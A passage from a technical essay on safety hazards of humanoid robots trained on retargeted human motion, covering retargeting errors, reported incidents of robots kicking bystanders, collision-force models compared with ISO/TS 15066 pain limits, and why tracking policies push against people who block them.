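Retargeted motion can also make the robot penetrate objects it holds. When Yang and colleagues retargeted people carrying boxes, GMR's scaled hand targets often lay inside the box. Some penetration occurred during 83% of the average clip, and the maximum depth averaged 8.5 cm. The same error in retargeting a hug or handshake could put the robot's target inside the other person, and a policy that follows the reference closely would press toward that target.

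Self-intersection is the same problem within one body. The solver matches points and orientations without accounting for the thickness of the legs, so one leg can pass through the other. A real robot attempting that motion would trip or hit itself.

Sudden jumps in joint angles are the retargeting artefact most likely to create a new danger for a bystander. *Make Tracking Easy* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that occurred when the retargeting software GMR processed a recording of a person slowly raising and lowering an arm. The robot's right shoulder reached its joint limit and stayed there from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds because the solver was stuck in a local optimum. When the solver escaped, the shoulder turned about 1.5 radians in 0.2 seconds, or about 7.5 radians per second. If the hand were half a metre from the shoulder's axis, it would move at almost 4 m/s. The software creates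 this hazard, so removing violent clips from the dataset would not prevent it.

Zhao and colleagues found such jumps in only 0.11% of GMR's frames, counting a jump whenever a joint turned more than 0.5 radians between frames. Parts of the robot intersected in 1.91% of frames, and at least one joint was within 0.05 radians of its limit in 43.21%. A neural network trained partly on physically simulated movements produced no jumps, and it reduced intersections to 0.87% of frames and joints near their limits to 16.80%. But the jump threshold can miss fast turns. At 30 frames per second, a turn of 1.5 radians spread evenly over 0.2 seconds is only 0.25 radians per frame, so it would not count as a jump.

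### What the errors do to a policy

Reinforcement learning can correct some of these errors, since a simulated robot cannot sink into the floor even if the reference motion does. To measure how much correction was possible, Araújo and colleagues obtained four versions of each of their 21 LAFAN1 sequences, which last from 5 seconds to just over two minutes. Three came from GMR, PHC and ProtoMotions, another open-source tool. The fourth was Unitree's own, made with unpublished software.

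The team trained 84 policies, one on each version, with the same rewards. Each policy then made 100 attempts in the training simulator, 4,096 in the same simulator with randomly varied conditions, and 100 in a second simulator running the robot's deployment software. An attempt succeeded if the robot reached the end without its height or tilt straying too far from the reference.

For 14 of the 21 movements, the choice of retargeting method hardly mattered. These are the success rates for the other seven under randomly varied conditions:

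| Movement | PHC | ProtoMotions | GMR | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk 2 | 53.54% | 99.98% | 100% | 100% |
| Turn 1 | 87.18% | 99.95% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Hop | 92.97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dance 1 | 0% | 99.24% | 99.46% | 99.95% |
| Dance 2 | 0.02% | 99.88% | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Dance 5 | 100% | 99.98% | 92.75% | 100% |
| Run, stop and go | 20.46% | 40.26% | 91.24% | 99.83% |

The worst results came from motions with visible errors. In PHC's versions of the first two dances, the body went through the floor, and in ProtoMotions' version of the run, the legs crossed. GMR's version of Dance 5 contained sudden jumps at the waist, and its success rate fell to 51% in the second simulator. The starting pose also affected success. In the second simulator, the policy trained on Unitree's version of Turn 1 succeeded in 47% of attempts when started from the first frame and in all of them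 when started from frame 49.

Even in a successful attempt, the robot could be in the wrong place. Across the 21 movements, the body parts of robots trained on GMR's references were on average 104 mm from their intended positions in the room, but 28 mm off when measured relative to the robot's root. The robot's pose was roughly right, but it stood about 10 cm from where it should have been, which could be enough for a kick meant to narrowly miss a bystander to hit them.

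### Adding forces to the calculation

Most retargeting software still ignores forces, partly for speed. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (Marew, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods, including its own, and found that only two took dynamics into account. The paper's geometric stage processes up to 9,156 frames per second, against 48 for GMR, so all of LAFAN1 would take about a minute instead of nearly three hours. A slower, optional stage then tests each movement in a physics simulator, and the team leaves out any that fail.

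Zhang, Haener and colleagues (2026), in *Kinodynamic Motion Retargeting for Humanoid Locomotion via Multi-Contact Whole-Body Trajectory Optimization*, start from measured forces. Their method, KDMR, uses recordings of people whose steps also registered on force sensors. The vertical force shows which foot is on the ground, and the speeds of the heel and toe show which part of it is planted. The software multiplies the measured forces by the ratio of the robot's mass to the person's as a first guess, then adjusts the whole movement until it satisfies

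$$D(q)\ddot q + H(q,\dot q) = B\tau + \sum_c J_c^\top\lambda_c$$

The left side contains the robot's inertia $D$ multiplied by its acceleration $\ddot q$, and a term $H$ for gravity and the effects of rotation. The right side contains the motor torques $\tau$, which $B$ maps to the joints, and the contact forces $\lambda_c$, which $J_c^\top$ converts into their effects on the joints. Further constraints stop planted feet from slipping, keep the contact forces within friction limits, and limit joint angles and torques.

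Policies trained on KDMR's references followed them more closely than policies trained on GMR's references followed theirs. The average position error was 9.1 mm with KDMR and 14.7 mm with GMR for walking, and 11.9 mm and 22.35 mm for twisting. Zhang and colleagues compared each policy with its own reference, so the lower errors mean that KDMR's movements are easier to follow, not that they are closer to the human's. The team tested only these two movements. KDMR took 88.6 seconds to retarget 800 frames of walking and 282.4 seconds for twisting, while GMR took 7 and 10 seconds.

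The method in *Direct Dynamic Retargeting for Humanoid Imitation Learning from Videos* needs no force measurements, because it searches inside a physics simulator. Geometric retargeting chooses the poses $Q$ that bring the robot's keypoints nearest to the human's. An indirect method then chooses motor commands $U$ that make a simulated robot follow the joint angles of $Q$. The direct method chooses commands by comparing the simulated robot with the human:

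$$\min_U\; d\big(FK(S(U)),\,x_{ref}\big)$$

$S(U)$ is the movement the commands produce in the simulator, and $FK$ converts its joint angles into keypoint positions. The reference $x_{ref}$ contains the human keypoints scaled by leg length, and $d$ measures the mismatch. At each step, the software tries 1,024 command sequences, keeps the best ten and generates new ones around them. It repeats this for five rounds.

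Compared with the indirect method, the direct method reduced the error at the hands and feet by 22% on movements from video and by 43% on motion capture. On motion capture, the share of runs in which the pelvis stayed within 10 cm of the reference rose from 31% to 56%. Copying joint angles is least accurate at the ends of the limbs because small errors at the hip or knee become larger at the foot. Making the movement physically realistic still adds some error. For the G1 on motion capture, the error at the hands and feet was 58 mm with the direct method and 38 mm with pure geometry, which can ignore balance. The direct method also produced a side kick, balanced on one leg, for a small physical robot, the R1.

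Li, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrack*, use reinforcement learning to repair the references. They first train a policy that has access to the simulator's complete state and the same torque limits as the real robot. This policy attempts each flawed reference, and the simulated robot's recorded motion becomes the new reference for a second policy, which receives only the information that the real robot's sensors provide.

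Before the repair, some part of the robot was inside the ground or another part for 20.3% of the time in LAFAN1 and 67.7% in AMASS, a large motion-capture collection. The repair reduced both figures to zero and moved the joints an average of 21 mm in LAFAN1 and 16 mm in AMASS from their original positions. On the hardest LAFAN1 movements, the final policy succeeded in 84.81% of attempts, compared with 70.04% for BeyondMimic. With the same policy, a real G1 performed 17 side flips in a row.

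Retargeting methods that include forces make the robot less likely to slip, jerk or topple onto someone, which gives bystanders some protection. But they also let the robot deliver a kick that would otherwise be clumsy or impossible.

### Limits for the robot and limits for a bystander

Developers choose retargeting constraints mainly to keep the robot working. Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Human2Humanoid*, explain that movements beyond the joint limits "may damage hardware or trigger emergency stops". Their neural network learns from separate collections of human and robot movement, with penalties for sliding feet, hovering feet and excessive joint angles. One fixed tracking policy completed 88.5% of the movements retargeted by their network, 86.9% of those from GMR and 71.2% of those from Unitree. Unitree's data had given the best results when Araújo and colleagues trained a new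 policy for each movement, so the result depends on the policy, the test movements and the retargeting.

*Movens-Zero* (2026) adds limits for a similar reason. Movements reconstructed from online video can require nearly the full capacity of the robot's motors, so its software adjusts each clip as a whole after GMR has processed it. The table shows how the common limits affect someone the robot might hit.

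| Limit | What it does for the robot | What it does for a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | Keeps joints away from their end stops | Restricts where a foot can reach, but not its speed |
| Motor torque | Rules out movements that the motors can't produce | Slows the build-up of speed, but does not cap the force of a blow |
| Joint speed | Keeps motors within their rated speed | Caps the speed of a blow, but at the motor's maximum |
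| Fixed stance foot | Prevents slipping | Makes a fall less likely, but also gives a kick firmer support |
| Distance between the robot's own parts | Prevents it from hitting itself | Nothing directly |
| Distance from the floor and objects | Prevents penetration | Helps only if the software models the person as an obstacle |

A torque limit restricts how hard a motor can push at any moment, but it doesn't limit the force of a blow from a moving limb. A motor limited to 50 newton-metres can press a foot, 60 cm from the joint, against a person with a force of about 83 newtons. If the same motor first swings the leg freely through one radian, it can give the leg up to 50 joules of kinetic energy, and the force of the blow then depends on how abruptly the leg stops.

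Yang and colleagues enforce more limits during retargeting than most, including limits on joint speed and distance from objects. Their G1 robot still reached 3.5 m/s and rotated at up to 15 rad/s during a wall flip. The distance constraint could in principle keep the robot's foot away from a person, but the software calculates the reference motion before deployment, when nobody knows where a bystander will stand.

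A developer could set the speed constraint in retargeting according to what a person can withstand instead of what a motor can achieve. Halving the speed of a movement cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. Slowing the movement would work for a wave or a reach, but a robot can't perform a jump at half speed, because gravity determines how long it stays in the air.

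## Recorded strikes on people and the force of a copied movement

Most of the limits that developers apply during retargeting are meant to protect the robot. Between December 2025 and September 2026, four widely shared videos showed the danger to people nearby. In three of them a humanoid robot hit someone, and in the fourth an engineer moved out of the way.

Knowing how the robot got its movement helps in judging what went wrong. The robot may have mirrored a person in real time, replayed a stored routine, or generated the movement itself from sensor data. A mirrored kick can go wrong because of delay or a missed step. A replayed kick goes ahead even if somebody has walked into its path. News reports often call all three kinds of robot autonomous or AI-driven, and in two of the four cases the accounts conflict on how the robot got its movement.

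### An operator hit by his own kick

A blogger posted the first video to the Chinese site Bilibili on 25 December 2025. An engineer in a motion-capture suit threw kicks and punches while a Unitree G1 copied him, and one of the robot's kicks hit him in the groin. He sank to his knees, and the robot, still mirroring him, did the same.

The accounts differ on the cause. Lam (2025) reported in *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator* that the robot copied the kick exactly, but the two were facing the same way and the engineer was within reach. Müller (2025) reported in *Reddit laughs as humanoid robot kicks its trainer between the legs* that the G1 missed a turn but still carried out the next kick. The blogger blamed a delay in the system. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor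 with machine-written summaries, treats the kick as an example of AI-driven robots malfunctioning.

A mirroring system can accurately reproduce the angles of the operator's hip and knee while the robot's body faces a different direction. If the robot fails to copy a quarter turn, each later kick is aimed 90 degrees away from the operator's intended direction.

Delay adds to the danger because the robot keeps moving briefly after the operator stops. The blogger hoped the lag would eventually fall to 0.1 seconds. Even then, a foot moving at 5 m/s would travel 50 cm during the lag, so an operator who saw the kick coming and froze could still be hit.

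Unitree responded that the buyer had developed the combat routine and that it had supplied only the hardware. This division of work may become more common. Lam also reported that Unitree had opened an app store that month where users can share movements and datasets for its robots. One person could then record a kick, another upload it and a third run it near a crowd, without any of them knowing the others.

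### A dance and a spinning kick in front of children

The second video shows a robot, probably a G1, dancing for a crowd in China in March 2026. NDTV reported that the robot's outstretched arms swung into a young boy's face during a routine of twirls and kicks in Shaanxi province. Handlers pulled the robot away, but it carried on with its programmed routine, which suggests that the movement was replayed.

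The details are less certain. NDTV dated the blow to 21 March, but Complex's *Humanoid Robot Accidentally Slaps Boy During Public Demo in China* said the video first appeared that day and that the robot "allegedly" struck the boy. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) places the dance in a shopping mall and attributes the injury to the robot's failure to detect the child. A robot replaying a dance may have had no way to detect him, in which case the robot did not malfunction.

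NDTV described a cordoned-off area, and Complex described the robot veering toward the spectators. A cordon protects people only if it leaves room for the robot's arm reach and any drift in position. The blow came from the kind of outstretched-arm movement that a search for violent clips misses.

The third incident did involve a martial arts movement. A robot, probably a G1, kicked a boy in the abdomen while performing close to children without clear barriers. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists the date as 1 June 2026 and the operator as the Urumqi Botanical Garden Amusement Park in Xinjiang. *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (Zwiezen, 2026) cites a *Shanghai Daily* report that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother found the staff slow to react.

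Accounts differ on how the kick was controlled. Gadget Review's *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China* describes a martial arts routine with a spinning manoeuvre, which suggests that the robot was replaying a stored movement. The boy's parents said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. Both accounts could be true if an employee pressed a button that started a stored kick. The incident database lists teleoperation among the systems that may have been involved, but lists the exact cause as unknown.

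Lim (2026) reported in the *Asia Business Daily* article *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* that the boy leaned close while the robot was already spinning. If so, even an attentive operator might have had too little time to stop it. An operator who starts a stored kick has to judge whether the space will stay clear until the movement ends.

A later case appears more serious than any of the four. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) reports that a Unitree robot giving a martial arts demonstration at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth, and her family settled with the museum's operator. The entry is dated 29 August, but its machine-written summary does not give the date of the kick or make clear whether the robot acted autonomously or "semi-autonomously".

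### The remote control in Shaoxing

In the September video, a humanoid kicks the remote control out of its operator's hand during a test. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) reported that the test took place in Shaoxing on 7 September. The operator dodged a second kick and was unhurt. The developers blamed either a fault in the control system's feedback or a motion sensor that had lost calibration.

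Reports differ on whose robot it was. iefimerida.gr's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026) identified it as a Unitree machine and reported that it nearly struck the engineer's face. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributed it to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both could be right, since research groups often buy Unitree robots. Accounts of the violence also differ. Filankembo (2026), in *Un robot devient fou et se déchaîne (encore) sur un humain*, described a barrage of kicks and punches, while Ζώταλη (2026), in *Κίνα*, described kicks into the air and credited the engineer's quick reaction with preventing worse.

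ChinaTechNews reported that the robot was supposed to mimic human movements, which could mean live mirroring or a policy trained on recordings. Neither is confirmed, and a faulty sensor could disrupt both. The developers' explanation makes this a weaker example of an inherited hazard than the December kick. A fault may have set the leg moving at the wrong time, but if the robot had learned to kick from human data, the fault could have triggered that learned kick.

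If the remote carried the stop button, losing it in the first kick also took away the engineer's quickest way to prevent the second. A stop control gives poor protection if it works only within the robot's kicking range.

### What the makers knew in July

Makers of humanoids told *The Wall Street Journal* that they were not aware of any of their machines seriously hurting or killing anyone. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier* summarised the newspaper's article of 4 July 2026, which also mentioned the kick in Xinjiang. The kick does not contradict the makers' statement, because the boy was reportedly not seriously hurt, but the museum case may, depending on when it happened and whether the makers had heard of it.

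The statement covers what the companies knew, and they may not hear about every injury at a show run by a buyer or a hire firm. The OECD's February entry, *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026), describes a humanoid that collided with an elderly spectator in Chengdu and injured them. It does not indicate how severe the injury was.

A handful of videos cannot establish an injury rate, because nobody knows how many hours humanoids have spent near crowds, and a video of a robot kicking a child spreads much further than one of an uneventful dance. The G1 may appear repeatedly because many people use it. NDTV gave its price as about $13,500, which is low for a humanoid.

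Factories have been more cautious than amusement parks. The *Journal*'s example was Agility, an American company whose robots work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car parts plant. A cage protects people outside it from a copied movement at any speed.

### A collision as two masses and a spring

The videos do not record how hard the robots hit, but a simple mechanical model can give a rough idea. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) work through the version behind the main safety limits for contact between robots and people. It represents the robot by its effective mass, $m_R$, and the part of the person's body that is hit by a second mass, $m_H$. A spring of stiffness $k$ between them represents flesh.

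The robot's mass arrives at speed $v$ and the person is standing still. As the spring compresses, it slows the robot and pushes the person away. Compression is greatest when the two move at the same speed, $v_*$. Momentum is conserved, so

$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R + m_H}\,v$$

The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought to the collision. The spring holds the difference:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}m_Rv^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_R+m_H)v_*^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

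The reduced mass $\mu$ is always smaller than either of the two masses, and it is close to the lighter mass when the other is much heavier.

A spring compressed by a distance $x$ stores $\frac{1}{2}kx^2$ and pushes back with a force $kx$. Setting the stored energy equal to $\frac{1}{2}\mu v^2$ gives the peak force and, turned round, the highest speed that keeps the force below a chosen limit $F_{max}$:

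$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

Peak force is proportional to speed and to the square root of the reduced mass, so halving the speed of a kick halves the force, while halving the effective mass of a light leg cuts it by a little under 30%.

The specification that sets the limits assumes that all the lost energy goes into deforming the body, with no bounce. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the load on the tissue peaks at the moment of greatest compression, before any bounce begins. However, the model leaves out the motors, which can keep pushing after first contact.

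### Limits based on pain

The force limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people. It describes four ways for people and robots to work together. Only one, called power and force limiting, allows for physical contact with a moving robot, and for this mode the specification sets a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each region of the human body.

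Much of the evidence comes from researchers at the University of Mainz, who applied slow, sustained pressure to 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the load at which each person began to feel pain. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much force, since tissue tolerates a brief load better than a lasting one.

In 2025 ISO revised ISO 10218-2, its main standard for industrial robot systems, and moved these contact limits unchanged into Annex M. The revision also dropped the term "collaborative robot". Only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings, can now count as collaborative. The tool matters because rounded edges do not make a robot arm safe if someone fits it with a blade.

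The table gives the specification's values for four body regions. The last column gives the speeds calculated from the model for a robot part with an effective mass of 3 kg. The specification gives no higher limit for brief contact with the face or forehead, so the speeds for those two regions are based on the limit for sustained contact.

| Body region | Sustained force limit | Brief force limit | Stiffness $k$ | Effective mass $m_H$ | Permitted speed |
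|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 1.3 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 1.1 m/s |
| Forehead | 130 N | none given | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.25 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | none given | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.18 m/s |

The acceptable speed at the abdomen is about seven times the acceptable speed at the face. The difference matters most for children, because their faces are at the height of an adult's waist or chest. Even for a hand with an effective mass of only 1 kg, the permitted speed at the face is about 0.26 m/s, far slower than an ordinary dance movement.

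These limits were written for industrial work, so they are useful for comparison but may not have applied to a show in an amusement park. Standards for humanoids are still being developed. In the undated article *Robot Makers Wrestle With How to Safely Pull the Plug on Humanoids*, Drew reported that companies were drafting standards for using humanoids in industry and that roboticists disagreed about how strict to be.

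### A kick to the abdomen at 5 m/s

A robot would kick an adult in the abdomen at 5 m/s if its foot were 65 cm from the hip and its leg swung at about 7.7 radians per second. That is roughly half the highest rotation rate that a G1 reached in the wall flip described earlier.

The effective mass of the leg is harder to estimate. The specification offers a shortcut, which is half the robot's moving mass plus whatever it is carrying. For a 35 kg G1 with nothing in its hands, that is 17.5 kg. But the shortcut was meant for industrial arms, and Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which it was often too cautious and sometimes missed local dangers. A better calculation uses the robot's pose:

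$$m_u = \left(u^\top J M^{-1} J^\top u\right)^{-1}$$

Here $M$ describes the inertia of all the joints, $J$ converts joint speeds into the velocity of the foot, and $u$ is the direction of the blow. The effective mass changes throughout a kick. It is fairly low when the leg swings sideways, because the leg can be stopped without stopping the trunk. It is higher when a nearly straight leg thrusts along its own length, because stopping the foot then means stopping much more of the body.

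If a uniform rod swings from one end, the effective mass at its tip is a third of its total mass, so a 9 kg leg would have an effective mass of 3 kg. Heavy motors near the hip lower this figure, and the spinning rotors inside them raise it. The table assumes plausible values of 3 kg and 6 kg, and includes the specification's shortcut for comparison.

| Effective mass of the leg | Reduced mass | Energy stored in the abdomen | Peak force | Speed that keeps the force to 220 N |
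|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 2.8 kg | 35 J | 835 N | 1.3 m/s |
| 6 kg | 5.2 kg | 65 J | 1,140 N | 1.0 m/s |
| 17.5 kg | 12.2 kg | 152 J | 1,740 N | 0.6 m/s |

For the 3 kg leg, the reduced mass is 3 × 40 / 43, or 2.79 kg. With a stiffness of 10 N/mm (10,000 N/m), a kick at 5 m/s produces a force of 5 × √(2.79 × 10,000), or 835 N, nearly four times the 220 N limit. At 220 N the abdomen has stored 2.4 joules, and this kick delivers about 14 times that energy.

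A robot that kept to the limit could hardly perform the kick. Slowing a 1.28-second spin kick from 5 to 1.3 m/s would stretch it to almost five seconds, and the robot would spend much of that time balancing on one foot.

The force also peaks too soon for the policy to do much about it. In the model, the peak comes $\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\mu/k}$ seconds after first contact, which is 26 milliseconds for the 3 kg leg and 36 for the 6 kg one. A policy that issues commands 50 times a second makes one or two decisions in that time. Reducing the first peak therefore requires lowering the robot's speed or effective mass before impact, or adding padding.

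A person with a wall behind them cannot move away, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the impact as a collision with an infinitely heavy body and using the stricter limits for sustained contact. The peak force from the 3 kg leg rises only slightly, to 866 N, but the permitted speed at the abdomen falls to 0.64 m/s. A barrier or a packed crowd directly behind a spectator could have a similar effect.

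In this model, a heavier robot produces a higher peak force, but only up to a limit. The reduced mass cannot exceed the person's 40 kg, so a blow at 5 m/s peaks at no more than about 3,160 N. However, a heavy robot still has most of its energy left after the peak and can knock the person over or carry them into something else. In October 2026 Unitree released a video of its new H2-X humanoid kicking in a car door. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) noted that the company intends it for security and emergency rescue, which may involve powerful kicks.

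### Where the model breaks down

The least realistic part of the model is the spring. With a stiffness of 10 N/mm, a force of 220 N compresses the abdomen by 2.2 cm, which is believable. At 835 N the compression is 8.4 cm, and at 1,140 N it is 11.4 cm. In a small child, that could be most of the distance from the navel to the back. Real tissue usually stiffens as it compresses, and a stiffening spring reaches a higher peak force for the same energy, so the calculated forces for fast kicks may be too low. But the model also assumes a square hit and no padding, and a glancing or padded blow would produce less force.

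The limits are based on adult volunteers and adult body masses. If a child of 18 kg had the same proportions as the specification's 75 kg adult, the effective mass of the trunk would be about 9.6 kg instead of 40 kg. The peak force from the 3 kg leg would drop from 835 N to about 756 N, because a lighter body is easier to push away. But the child would be moving at 1.2 m/s at the moment of greatest compression, compared with 0.35 m/s for the adult, and would be more likely to be knocked down. The calculation also uses the adult stiffness because no better value was available, and the amount of force a child's abdomen can take cannot be determined from the adult pain limit.

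The limits mark the force at which pain begins. A blow above 220 N will probably hurt, but one at four times the pain limit will not necessarily cause injury. Pain generally begins at a lower force than injury does, so Zanella and colleagues regard these limits as a cautious standard for preventing injury. Data on mild injuries are scarce because researchers cannot injure volunteers. Most injury thresholds come from tests on dead bodies and crash-test dummies and from reconstructed accidents, which are more useful for studying broken bones than bruises.

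The injury a strike causes depends on contact area as well as force and energy. A needle does more damage than a foam ball delivering the same energy because it concentrates that energy on a tiny area. The specification therefore limits pressure as well as force. Zanella and colleagues calculate that where pressure is the binding limit, doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed. For a kick, this favours a broad, padded foot over a hard toe or heel edge, although the broader foot helps little if it hits someone's teeth.

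The model still supports the limited conclusion that, with any reasonable effective mass for the leg, a kick to the abdomen at several metres per second exceeds the pain limit several times over. This holds even for a small robot whose copied kick has much less energy than the performer's. The boy in Xinjiang doubled over and was reportedly not seriously hurt, which is consistent with a force well above the pain threshold, although the force cannot be calculated from his reaction.

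### The figure of 100 newtons

Lim's article put the G1's kicking force at about 100 newtons, "comparable to the impact delivered by a 10-kilogram object", but gave no source or measurement. A 10 kg object resting on a table presses down with 98 newtons, so the comparison describes a weight at rest. A falling 10 kg object could deliver far more force, depending on its speed and how quickly it stopped.

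The 100 N figure is too low for a fast kick. In the model, a leg with an effective mass of 3 kg produces that force at 0.6 m/s, which is slower than a stroll. To produce only 100 N at 5 m/s, the leg's effective mass would have to be about 40 grams. A 100 N kick would also have been permitted in a factory, because that force is below the specification's limit for sustained pressure on an adult's abdomen.

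One possible explanation is a confusion of force with torque. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) quotes a passage from the website *Futurism* that gives the torque of the robot's joints as more than 100 newton-metres. Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot* quotes Unitree's own maximum of 120 newton-metres. Neither figure is the force of a kick, because a swinging leg hits with the energy it has built up over the whole swing.

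A laboratory could measure the effective mass of a kick without much difficulty by having the robot kick a force sensor behind a spring and padding that imitate the abdomen, and repeating the test at several speeds and with several kinds of kick. The measured value would replace the assumed one.

### Impact tests alleged in a lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the American company Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025, alleging that it had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. According to the complaint, he ran impact tests on one of its humanoids and measured forces about twenty times the threshold of pain, which he estimated to be more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

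Figure AI denied the allegations. The company said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit the claims in court.

The alleged force is physically possible. If the threshold was the specification's 130 N for the forehead, a force twenty times as high would be 2,600 N. In the two-mass model, an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg would produce this force by hitting a head at about 4.4 m/s, which a fast humanoid arm could plausibly reach. This doesn't show that the tests took place as described, or that the robot would move so fast in normal use. To check the claim, an outside engineer would need to know the arm's speed, the test device's stiffness, and the commands the robot was following.

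## Why motion-tracking policies push back when they touch someone

The collision model in the previous section covers only the first few hundredths of a second of contact, until the force peaks. After that, the robot's response depends on its tracking policy. If a person's body stops the arm partway through a copied wave, a typical policy makes the arm press harder, because training rewarded it for closing the gap between the arm and the reference motion and barely penalized the force needed to do so.

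### A reward for being in the right place

Most tracking policies still use a version of the DeepMimic reward, the weighted sum of four exponential scores set out in the first section. Peng and colleagues gave most of the weight to the pose score. Its formula and the one for joint velocities are

$$r_{pose} = \exp\Big(-2\sum_j \Delta\theta_j^2\Big), \qquad r_{vel} = \exp\Big(-0.1\sum_j \Delta\dot\theta_j^2\Big)$$

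where $\Delta\theta_j$ is the error at joint $j$ in radians and $\Delta\dot\theta_j$ is the error in its angular velocity.

Suppose a person is standing in the way of the robot's arm and stops it 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees, short of the reference. If the hand is 40 cm from the shoulder, it ends up 12 cm from its reference position. The pose score drops to 0.84 and the hands-and-feet score to 0.56. If the arm in the reference is still swinging at 2 radians per second, the velocity score drops to 0.67. The policy loses about a fifth of its reward at every step until the arm pushes past the person. The formula has no term for the force on the person, so the policy isn't penalized for pushing.

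Newer systems keep the exponentials and change the details. In BeyondMimic, Liao and colleagues give equal weight to four errors, in position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity, each averaged over a chosen set of body parts:

$$r_{task} = \sum_{\chi} \exp\left(-\bar e_\chi / \sigma_\chi^2\right)$$

Here $\bar e_\chi$ is the mean squared error of type $\chi$, and $\sigma_\chi$ sets how much error the reward tolerates. Luo and colleagues built SONIC on the same settings and added more terms:

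| What the policy has to match | Tolerance $\sigma$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the root | 0.3 m | 0.5 |
| Orientation of the root | 0.4 rad | 0.5 |
| Positions of body parts relative to the root | 0.3 m | 1 |
| Orientations of body parts relative to the root | 0.4 rad | 1 |
| Linear velocities of body parts | 1 m/s | 1 |
| Angular velocities of body parts | 3.14 rad/s | 1 |
| Positions of the head, wrists and ankles | 0.1 m | 2 |

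The last row has the tightest position tolerance and the largest weight, and it covers the parts of the robot most likely to touch somebody. If one wrist is 12 cm out of place, that term falls from 2 to 1.5. SONIC's reward also penalizes unwanted contact, but only by a flat 0.1 for each body part that presses on something with more than 1 newton, and it exempts the wrists and ankles. A policy can therefore get more reward by pressing a forearm into someone than by letting the hand lag behind the reference motion.

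Large deviations can end a training attempt as well as lower the reward. Liao and colleagues stop an attempt when the height of a hand or foot strays too far from the reference, and the policy loses whatever reward it would have earned in the rest of the clip. Giving way to a strong downward pull on the arm could end an attempt this way.

### Practising against pushes

Nobody touches the simulated robot during this kind of training, so the policy's response to a person comes from what it learned about other disturbances. Luo and colleagues periodically change the velocity of the robot's root by up to 0.5 m/s along each horizontal axis. For a 35 kg robot, a 0.5 m/s change equals a 100-newton shove lasting about 0.18 seconds. The reward function stays the same during the shove, so the best response is to return to the reference motion as quickly as possible. This helps the robot stay upright,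 but the policy has no input that distinguishes a shove from a child's shoulder in the path of the arm.

Margolis and colleagues argue that combining a tracking reward with random forces teaches a policy to be as stiff as it can, because it has to follow the same path whatever is pushing on it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CompliantBot* by training two policies for the G1, one with a BeyondMimic-style reward and one with the same reward plus sustained pulls on the robot's body. In simulation, they then pulled on each robot with a steady force of 5 or 10 newtons, at seven places on the body and in eight directions. The robot trained without pulls gave way by an average of 9.96 cm, and the one trained with them by 6.80 cm. Both also tended to yield less as training went on, so a developer who trains a policy for longer to improve its tracking may also be making it stiffer.

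In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on a physical G1. They pushed its wrist with a handheld force gauge while its base stayed in place. Moving the arm took a peak of 24.59 newtons with an ordinary tracking policy and 51.14 newtons with one that had trained against forces of up to 30 newtons. But training against forces doesn't make a policy stiffer in every situation. When they simulated someone trying to pull free of the robot's hug, the force at the robot's hand settled at more than 20 newtons with the ordinary policy and went a little above 13 with the force-trained one.

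A policy can become hard to disturb even if it is never pushed in training. Peng and colleagues applied no pushes in training, yet their simulated human stayed upright when pushed sideways at the pelvis with 600 newtons for 0.2 seconds in the middle of a spin kick. They suspect that random noise in the policy's own actions during training prepared it for such pushes. Staying upright is not the same as pushing back, but a policy that has learned to correct its own small errors will also push against a person who causes one.

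### The force from a blocked arm

Once the arm has stopped, only the spring term of the joint controller is still pushing. Assume that the gain at the shoulder, $K_p$, is 40 newton-metres per radian and that the policy leaves its target on the reference, 0.3 radians beyond the blocked arm. Ignoring the arm's own weight, the steady force at a hand 0.4 m from the shoulder is

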